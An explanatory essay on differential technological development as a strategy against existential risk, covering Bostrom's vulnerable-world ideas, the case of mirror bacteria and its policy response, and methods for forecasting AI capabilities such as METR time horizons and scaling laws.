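# Foresight and Steering of Technological Progress as a Strategy for Reducing Existential Risk

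## What is the strategy, and what does it assume?

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing those that lower it, so that protections arrive before the dangers. Its supporters expect to foresee some dangerous inventions and to have some influence over when each one appears, but they don't expect to stop them for good. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival have discussed the idea since the early 2000s, and it later entered the literature on innovation policy.

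The strategy aims to reduce existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined in *Existential Risks* as risks of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify, however terrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes this definition for setting the bar needlessly high and treating planetary-scale violence as a lesser category. That is a fair worry about where attention goes, but the strategy does not depend on the high bar, since the reasoning about the order in which technologies are developed holds for any technology capable of great harm. The bar still matters because people usually make technologies safe by trial and error, which cannot work if an error causes extinction.

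### Why order matters

*Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter by Sandberg, gives a historical example. Long sea voyages came before vaccines, and European ships carried diseases to the Americas, where people had no protection against them. Sandberg sees no strong reason for that order. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. Sandberg argues that if vaccines had come before the voyages, they would have prevented the massive pandemics of the New World. Either order ends with the same inventions, but far fewer people die in the interval if vaccines come first.

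The example is slightly too simple, because the people most likely to have brought vaccines to the peoples of the Americas were their conquerors. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) observes that a vaccine can become a weapon when its owners deny it to some group. Protection therefore has to reach the places where the danger will strike before the danger does.

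Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous technology appears twenty years before its antidote, and that each year in between carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the whole interval is about 18 per cent. If researchers develop the antidote fifteen years sooner, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, even though nobody has prohibited anything and the world ends up with the same two technologies.

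Timing can also matter where no specific antidote exists. Bostrom argues in later work that if civilisation is slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions, then the later one arrives, the better prepared the world will be. It is far from obvious that civilisation is improving in this way.

### From nanotechnology to innovation policy

Bostrom introduced the term in the 2002 paper while discussing why bans on technologies are hard to enforce completely. Bostrom thought a complete ban was nearly impossible for a technology that has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. An incomplete ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore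 recommended building defences against nanotechnology before many independent powers had the offensive version, and promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

The same passage lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening, because it would help against the other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on it as an example of the strategy, and wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger gets the most public attention. In 2002 that was nanotechnology. This should worry anyone who wants to apply the principle, because people who accept it can draw opposite advice from it within a generation.

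In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the idea to ask when advanced AI should arrive relative to other powerful technologies. The philosopher Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that when a risky technology is too difficult to prevent, speeding up protective ones relative to it may still reduce existential risk. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the title refers to a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey, not a cliff from which people can and should pull back.

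The version now closest to ordinary policy came from Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg. In a preprint, *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) presented the approach as one way to generate options, which policymakers would then have to assess more fully. They stated that it was not a replacement for wider governance of innovation. *Science and Public Policy* published the paper two years later under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*. In that version, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) lead with climate change, where governments and companies developed low-emission technologies sooner than they otherwise would have, in order to limit a known harm. They propose doing the same for risks from synthetic biology and AI, addressing one specific risk at a time across a whole portfolio of technologies.

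The response to climate change is good evidence that societies can shift the order of inventions on purpose, but weaker evidence that they can do so for existential risks. Warming builds up gradually and scientists can measure it along the way, so there were decades to make solar panels cheaper. People may not have that much warning or time to prepare for a new pathogen.

### Protective technologies

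A protective technology is one that lowers the risk from another technology. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and Sandberg's chapter gives examples.

A safety technology changes the risky technology itself so that it does less harm. For example, permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make it harder for someone who seizes a weapon to set it off. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, that installation lagged for years, and that officers may deliberately have set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety devices often achieve little when engineers add them late, which is the argument about order applied to a single project.

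A defensive technology reduces the harm from a risky technology without changing the risky technology itself. For example, large quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are developing ciphers that would withstand them. This is one of the clearest examples of the strategy, because the defenders know what the threat will be and are trying to finish before it arrives.

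A substitute technology gives the same benefit at lower risk. A familiar example is using solar power instead of coal. Industry has also found replacements for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, but one could as easily call them safety technologies, since they are parts of the car. The label matters mainly because it affects who has to cooperate. The builders of a risky technology must agree to install a safety technology, or a regulator must make them. Outsiders can often develop a defensive technology without the builders' permission, while a substitute needs customers to choose it.

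### The technology completion conjecture

An obvious objection, raised in the introductory essay *Differential technological development*, is that steering is futile if every feasible technology arrives sooner or later. Supporters of the strategy tend to accept something like the objection's premise, which is called the technology completion conjecture.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) claims that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will in time obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The claim covers only whether humanity obtains a capability, such as flight, not which devices provide it or whether anyone uses it. Bostrom allows that funding one line of research brings some capabilities sooner than others, but he argues that the neglected ones will also arrive, either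 by an indirect route or because general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Historical examples offer only limited evidence. Sandberg mentions Leonardo da Vinci's flying airscrew, which anticipated the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's calculating machine, conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. Such cases show that old visions can come true, but they are a selection of successes, and no finite record could refute a claim about the whole future. A better argument starts from the number of people who can act. Suppose that a technology would be a net harm and that each of *n* well-meaning laboratories has an independent probability *p* of misjudging this and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 63 per cent for a hundred laboratories and more than 99 per cent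 for five hundred. Bostrom and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect can help, since a protective project also needs only one willing funder.

The curse weakens if the laboratories share information or answer to a common authority, so it supports the conjecture only for a world with many independent actors, which is a fair description of the present one.

### The urn of inventions

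The conjecture becomes alarming if one of the capabilities yet to be developed is ruinous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

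Nuclear weapons turned out grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and that would have spread the secret.

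The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that continued development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual within their borders, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade, which is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

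Together, the conjecture and the urn count against relying on permanent prohibition. If research continues, someone eventually obtains the forbidden capability, and if it is a black ball, obtaining it once may be enough to destroy civilization. Ending research everywhere would avoid this, but Bostrom regards that outcome as an existential catastrophe in its own right. The conjecture also applies to protective capabilities, so far as they are possible, which leaves the order in which dangerous and protective capabilities arrive as the thing to influence.

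This argument has limits that its supporters do not always state. It is a reason not to expect a ban to last forever, but temporary bans remain one way to change the order in which technologies are developed. Nielsen thinks Bostrom's 2002 paper is too dismissive of them, because people have good reason to fit locks on a house even though locks will not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also suggests that public opposition has stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without an outright ban. The argument also does not rule out lasting restraint in how a technology is used. Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

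Bostrom concedes that reordering technological development also offers no solution on its own where protection is much harder to develop than the destructive technology, or where destruction still has the advantage over protection at technological maturity. For those cases, he turns to much stronger global governance and to preventive policing backed by surveillance.

### If the assumptions are wrong

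Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a capability that they could have developed, even though research continues. Sandberg grants that the conjecture is false if read strictly, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and resources are finite. He finds this uninteresting because he thinks what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can get any significant capability that some person or small group in it wants.

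Someone who rejects the conjecture on the stronger ground that early choices can permanently close off whole branches of technology should reach a different conclusion from Sandberg's. Permanently banning a technology, or never starting to develop it, becomes a serious option. Steering would matter more, since it could change which technologies are ever developed as well as when. Protective technologies would no longer be guaranteed either, so a vaccine method that nobody funds might never exist. A laboratory could no longer defend dangerous work by saying that others are bound to do it anyway. Sandberg goes some way towards this view, calling the threat a good reason for coordinated efforts to stop the conjecture from coming true.

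The strategy can rest on a much weaker assumption than the full conjecture, namely that nobody can count on a ban to last through the decades when protection is missing.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable. People who believe this can pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol or asbestos. Nielsen held that view for most of his life but now doubts that it should apply for ever. He thinks disagreement over which hypothesis is true underlies many disputes about existential risk, and no acceptable experiment would settle it.

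### Caution, halts and acceleration

Differential technological development compares technologies with one another and will often recommend going faster, though people easily mistake it for general caution. The best-known statement of caution is the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted by the Rathenau Instituut's *RECIPES* project, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. This principle concerns how much proof to demand before acting against a threat. A cautious regulator might slow a new vaccine platform because its side effects are uncertain, but one following differential technological development would also have to consider what happens if the platform arrives after the pathogen.

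The strategy differs even more from halting all progress. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom classed permanent technological arrest as an existential disaster because it would prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential. He added that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential risk without technology.

General acceleration also favours invention, but it doesn't involve choosing which technologies to speed up. One reader took the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* to recommend advancing as fast as possible, because benefits and harms are hard to predict, dangerous technologies such as AI can also protect, and the people who steer technology have motives of their own. The reader thought this conclusion was probably wrong, but wasn't very confident. All three reasons are serious, but speeding everything up equally doesn't change the order in which technologies arrive,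 and whether faster progress lowers the total risk depends on how risk varies with pace. A programme called "d/acc", from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is closer to the strategy because it favours accelerating defensive technology in particular. Nielsen sees considerable overlap between d/acc and Bostrom's ideas, and notes that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to make markets reward protection.

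### What has to be true for it to work

Sandbrink and colleagues name two conditions: people must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and they must be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are achievable, but only sometimes.

The original urn meets neither condition. As Bostrom acknowledges, no one can choose which ball to draw first if the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise. He therefore changes the metaphor in three ways. The balls have textures that correlate with their colours, so a person can get some clue about a ball's colour before drawing it. Elastic bands join some of the balls, so drawing one pulls others along with it. Finally, a crowd of prospectors all grab at once, in place of one person drawing carefully.

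A ball's texture stands for what people can anticipate about a technology before it is developed. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more powerful than conventional ones long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Smooth balls are technologies whose uses are hard to foresee. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and, as Sandberg recounts, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber.

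Some technologies depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass, so a funder who advances one may also advance a dangerous related one. Many others develop slowly and independently, so the order in which they arrive is largely a matter of chance and can be influenced. Some ideas are known for a long time but go unused until somebody invests in them.

The two conditions are harder to meet together than separately, because a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become known. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology. With stealth technology, for example, Soviet officials could easily have kept Ufimtsev's results secret in the 1960s, but they saw no value in them then. By the time the value was clear, the United States had the results.

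## How can a danger be recognised before the technology exists?

Nobody can safety-test a technology that does not exist yet, so people have to infer its dangers from physical or biological limits, from devices that already work, or from the pooled judgement of experts. These methods can show that a dangerous technology is possible but not when it might arrive, which forecasters estimate by other means.

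### Limits and precursors

Physicists did not need a bomb design to see what nuclear energy could mean for weapons. They had known since the early 1900s, from radioactive decay, roughly how much more energy nuclear changes release than chemical ones. A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, roughly ten electronvolts per molecule of TNT. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts. One kilogram of uranium-235 would release about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT if every nucleus split.

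Knowing a technology's theoretical limit is not enough to judge whether anyone can reach it. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed useful atomic power as moonshine in 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima. But the same kind of reasoning can sometimes help identify what must be developed first. Sandberg mentions Emanuel Swedenborg, who observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. Anyone who accepted this could have followed progress in engines and ignored most attempts to fly.

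Extrapolating from an earlier technology is easier when progress is gradual. One of Sandberg's examples is large language models. People could foresee their use for scams and disinformation by imagining older language software working better. Steady trends help further, as with the cost of reading and copying DNA, which has fallen so regularly that we can predict a time when keeping a genome private will be nearly impossible.

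People can correctly predict how a device will develop and still misjudge its effects. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Inventors of other weapons have made the same claim, and Sandberg says it was false each time.

### Horizon scanning

A horizon scan is an organised search for developments that few people have noticed yet. In 2017 Bonnie Wintle, William Sutherland and colleagues published one in the journal eLife, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. They recruited participants from Britain and the United States to look for emerging issues that could matter globally and were little known outside the field. The participants proposed 70 issues and scored them individually, and the organisers used the scores to shorten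 the list. The participants then discussed the remaining issues and scored them again, still individually, so that nobody had to defer in public to the most senior person present. The final list of 20 included human genome editing, the manufacture of illegal drugs by engineered organisms, and platform technologies for responding to pandemics.

Some of those choices look good in hindsight. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, and in 2020 companies used messenger RNA, a platform technology, to make vaccines against Covid-19. These are weak tests of the method. A heading such as "human genome editing" contains no specific prediction, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a mistake, and geneticists were already arguing about edited embryos in 2015. There is little systematic evidence on how such lists fare. Sutherland and colleagues reviewed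 their first conservation scan after ten years and found that some of its topics, such as microplastic pollution, had become prominent. That is mildly encouraging, although they were assessing their own work.

Organisations still use the method, now on a larger scale. *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, drew on 192 scientists and technologists. But none of the twenty headings in the 2017 list concerned mirror life, which many biologists now regard as one of the worst dangers their field could produce. More participants might not have filled this gap, since another group of experts considered mirror life two years later and recommended building it.

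### How biologists came to fear mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse them all at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

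Stephen Ornes' article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Northern Virginia in February 2019 looking for exciting, high-risk ideas that the US National Science Foundation should fund. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. That year, the foundation awarded a three-million-dollar grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from December 2024, explains that most scientists who had considered the question expected mirror life to interact so little with ordinary life that it would be harmless.

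The doubts came from people working on biosecurity. One of them, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested looking into the risks, and in 2019 the organisation began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt at the MIT Media Lab to study biosecurity questions, including this one. The participants in the Virginia workshop could draw on the same published biology, but they had set out to find exciting projects, and they found one even though ethicists were present. This suggests that the question a panel is asked matters at least as much as its members' expertise.

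The study that followed grew to 38 authors, who published a short article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report in December 2024. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) say in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical about the danger at first. Two of them, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had earlier hoped to help create mirror life.

### The argument for the danger

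Adamala and colleagues point out that a mirror bacterium, left alone with suitable food, would work exactly as well as the ordinary strain it copied. Some nutrients have no handedness, and natural environments and animal bodies contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow. So a mirror bacterium could plausibly survive outside the laboratory.

Other organisms would respond differently to mirror bacteria than to ordinary ones. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, but experiments have already shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in its tissues and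 might kill it. They would not need the special adaptations that most pathogens need for a particular host, so they might also endanger animals and plants.

Outside the body, the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might not be able to digest them. Adamala and colleagues fear that these bacteria could then spread and evolve like an invasive species, repeatedly exposing people, animals and crops to infection.

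The paper's claims become openly less certain as the argument proceeds. It treats resistance to natural viruses as intrinsic and immune evasion as likely, but says only that it "cannot rule out" the worst case, in which lethal infections sweep through a large fraction of plant and animal species. Nobody has tested a whole mirror organism, and the only direct test would be to build one. The biggest step in the argument is therefore the inference from how single molecules behave to how a living cell would behave in an ecosystem.

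Laboratories could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient that nature does not supply. The authors reply that evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and that once such an organism existed, removing the safeguard on purpose would be comparatively easy. They also do not expect defences to suffice. The technical report, as quoted by the journalist Hanks, gives mirror viruses designed to attack the bacteria "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that only a few existing antibiotics would work, and that protecting every threatened species would probably be impossible. If that is right, protective technology cannot arrive before mirror life, because nothing adequate is in prospect, and foresight would have to lead to prevention.

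Preventing the creation of mirror bacteria seems to give up unusually little. Mirror molecules might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues see few other benefits from mirror bacteria, and WHO agrees. Someone could therefore think the worst case quite unlikely and still conclude that the benefits don't justify the risk.

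The 2024 Science article judged the capability to create mirror life to be at least a decade away and dependent on large investments. A 2025 Think Global Health article by two of the same writers gave a range of 10 to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) gives the same range. Nobody has yet brought even an ordinary bacterium to life from entirely non-living parts. The geneticist George Church, who co-wrote the Science article, has sounded less relaxed. He said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work, in a remark quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

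### Who disputes it

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, is the most prominent named critic. He argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and that the alarm is premature. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also reported that some researchers questioned calling for moratoriums so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it.

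Adamala and colleagues accept part of Ellington's point, agreeing that a mirror cell would be handicapped because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. They think freedom from predators might outweigh this handicap in some environments, but nobody has measured either effect. Competing poorly would also matter less inside an animal that cannot mount a defence, where the bacterium would need only enough food to keep dividing. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports a doubt about this case from British science advisers, who observed that a reversed structure might help a bacterium escape immunity but might also hinder some of the ways in which bacteria infect cells.

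The objection that restrictions would come too early is weaker than it looks, at least for work aimed directly at creating a mirror organism. Waiting for a documented threat means waiting until the organism exists, and its release might be irreversible. The objection is stronger against restrictions on related research, because their drawbacks begin immediately.

### The response so far

Scientists were the first to act. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two contributors to Think Global Health wrote that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. That is a remarkable result for a voluntary appeal, although the claim rests on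 what people in the field know, and no inspector has checked it.

Official bodies then took up mirror life. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the subject. WHO published its guidance in February 2026. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns of a possible catastrophic threat to humanity and calls for a global forum to define red lines well before the technology is feasible. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations under four co-chairs, including the president of the European Research Council and the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

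The strongest government action was a policy from the United States Government (2026), dated 20 July, that bars federal funding for several kinds of high-risk biological research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points to a footnote that extends the prohibition to creating mirror organisms. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. It adds that no government had yet banned mirror life by law, and that scientists disagreed about whether to do so now.

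CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy applied only to federally supported work, that implementation was due in mid-November, and that officials would explore ways to cover private funding. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy's broad categories would impede preparation for outbreaks. This objection was to the whole policy, which mostly deals with ordinary pathogens, so it is not evidence that ASM opposes the clause on mirror life.

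Deciding where research should stop is harder than agreeing on the principle. Adamala and colleagues want to stop work aimed at creating a mirror organism or a few precursors that would bring scientists close to one, such as a complete mirror genome, but they want research on individual mirror molecules to continue. WHO notes that some scientists would draw the line earlier, at the mirror ribosome, the reversed form of the machine that cells use to make proteins. Drawing the line earlier leaves a wider margin of safety but gives up more useful chemistry.

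### A danger nobody saw

The Soviet censors who let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish the research behind the stealth bomber had the finished work in front of them and still missed its military use. Ufimtsev had developed a mathematical method for calculating how waves scatter from edges and surfaces. It became militarily important when engineers had computers that could apply it to the shape of an entire aircraft, and a strong reason to want an aircraft that radar could hardly see. A censor could have read every page without finding a weapon, because the danger depended on combining the method with things the censor did not have in mind. With mirror bacteria, by contrast, the feared harm comes from their defining property, reversed chirality.

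In a chapter based partly on the research with Sandbrink and colleagues, Sandberg uses such contrasts to identify when anticipation is likely to work. It is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, as with nuclear energy or experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible. It is also easier when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects, as cars did. Sandberg expects much less success with general-purpose technologies and with indirect effects that arise through several intermediate steps.

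These conditions are not equally useful for existential risks. Slow spread lets people see some harm and correct it, but that doesn't help if the first serious harm is irreversible. Incremental improvement is only a partial guide to mirror life. Chemists are making longer mirror molecules step by step, but the change from a collection of molecules to a cell that copies itself could be abrupt. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a strategy in which RAND researchers conclude that there are few reliable early warning signs. Recognising the danger in advance therefore depends almost entirely on the technology's defining feature. That feature was enough for biologists to recognise the danger once somebody had a reason to look.

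### When the warning is itself a hazard

Publishing a warning also spreads the dangerous idea. Bostrom calls a risk that arises from spreading true information an information hazard, and a careful study of how a catastrophe could happen is an obvious candidate. The mirror-life paper had to discuss feasibility to show that the danger was worth worrying about, and a malicious reader can use the same pages. The paper considers it possible, though hard to imagine, that an extremist group would want a mirror-life weapon.

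The scientists published their warning about mirror life anyway, and the case for doing so is fairly strong. The idea was already public, and the National Science Foundation had funded work on it. According to the technical report, if nobody raised serious concerns, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default. Silence would have kept the warning from the people most likely to create it, while hiding little from anyone hostile who read the scientific literature. Publishing also made sense because no one can act on the idea soon, so governments have years to respond. RAND's researchers make a similar argument about policy. They say secrecy is infeasible when materials and skills are spread around the world, and that it would breed mistrust between rival powers.

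In other cases, a public warning could easily do more harm than good. If a danger needed only cheap materials and nobody was working towards it, a warning would prevent few accidents and might inspire an attack. Leo Szilard faced a version of this problem with the nuclear chain reaction. Researchers in that position may do better to tell a few people who can prepare a defence, although those people then have to act without the outside criticism that Adamala and colleagues invited.

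The unilateralist's curse applies to warnings too. Several people may discover the same danger, and whichever of them most underestimates the harm of disclosure decides for everyone. Discoverers can consult each other before publishing. They can also publish the conclusion without the method, so that the public learns what to avoid without learning how to do it. Once a danger is public, the remaining choice is how to describe it. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments lead the communication, use analogies carefully and prepare for misperceptions in advance.

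## How do researchers estimate when a dangerous AI capability will arrive?

AI forecasters have more evidence than the biologists who put mirror life 10 to 30 years away. Those biologists had to rely on judgement because no measurement tracks how close laboratories are to a living mirror cell. AI developers release new models every few months, outsiders can test them, and forecasters can extend the trend from several years of scores. Researchers also make predictions from the computing power used in training, test models directly for dangerous capabilities, and ask experts what they expect.

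### Extrapolating measured trends

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take such a person two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner. A long horizon is worth watching as a precursor to dangerous capabilities because many dangerous projects, such as breaking into a well-defended network, can take skilled people days or weeks.

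METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures, which one can write as

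*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and on 20 per cent of tasks four times as long.

The curve smooths over a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

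The 2025 paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2024 has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

The newest values are imprecise because the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of its tasks. The task length at which such a model would fail half the time lies beyond the data, so small changes in the fitted curve shift the estimate a long way. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already pointed to the interval for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude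 Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

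Even when a time horizon is measured accurately, equal proportional increases in it can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the pace of progress across the easier range could predict that AI will complete long tasks sooner than it actually will.

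Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score every task, that few tasks punish mistakes, and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that the tasks are artificial and says that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with records of how staff at Google and OpenAI use their companies' models. The models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from the benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they may need up to ten times as long as an expert in that field.

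If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, and each doubling took four months, the delay would be about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. But an attacker doesn't always need the reliability that a company wants from an assistant. Someone who can try the same break-in a hundred times for little money may accept a model that rarely succeeds.

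### Predicting ability from training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, lets developers make some predictions before they build it. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error at this is called its loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly as

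*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is compute, *L*₀ is the error that no amount of training removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit on small models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times more compute would remove about 11 per cent of the removable error. The method works well for loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

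The danger comes from particular skills rather than from low loss itself, and those skills don't improve as smoothly as loss does. If a task has 50 steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 61 per cent. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability when someone scores only the finished task. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model can improve greatly at a rare skill while its loss hardly changes.

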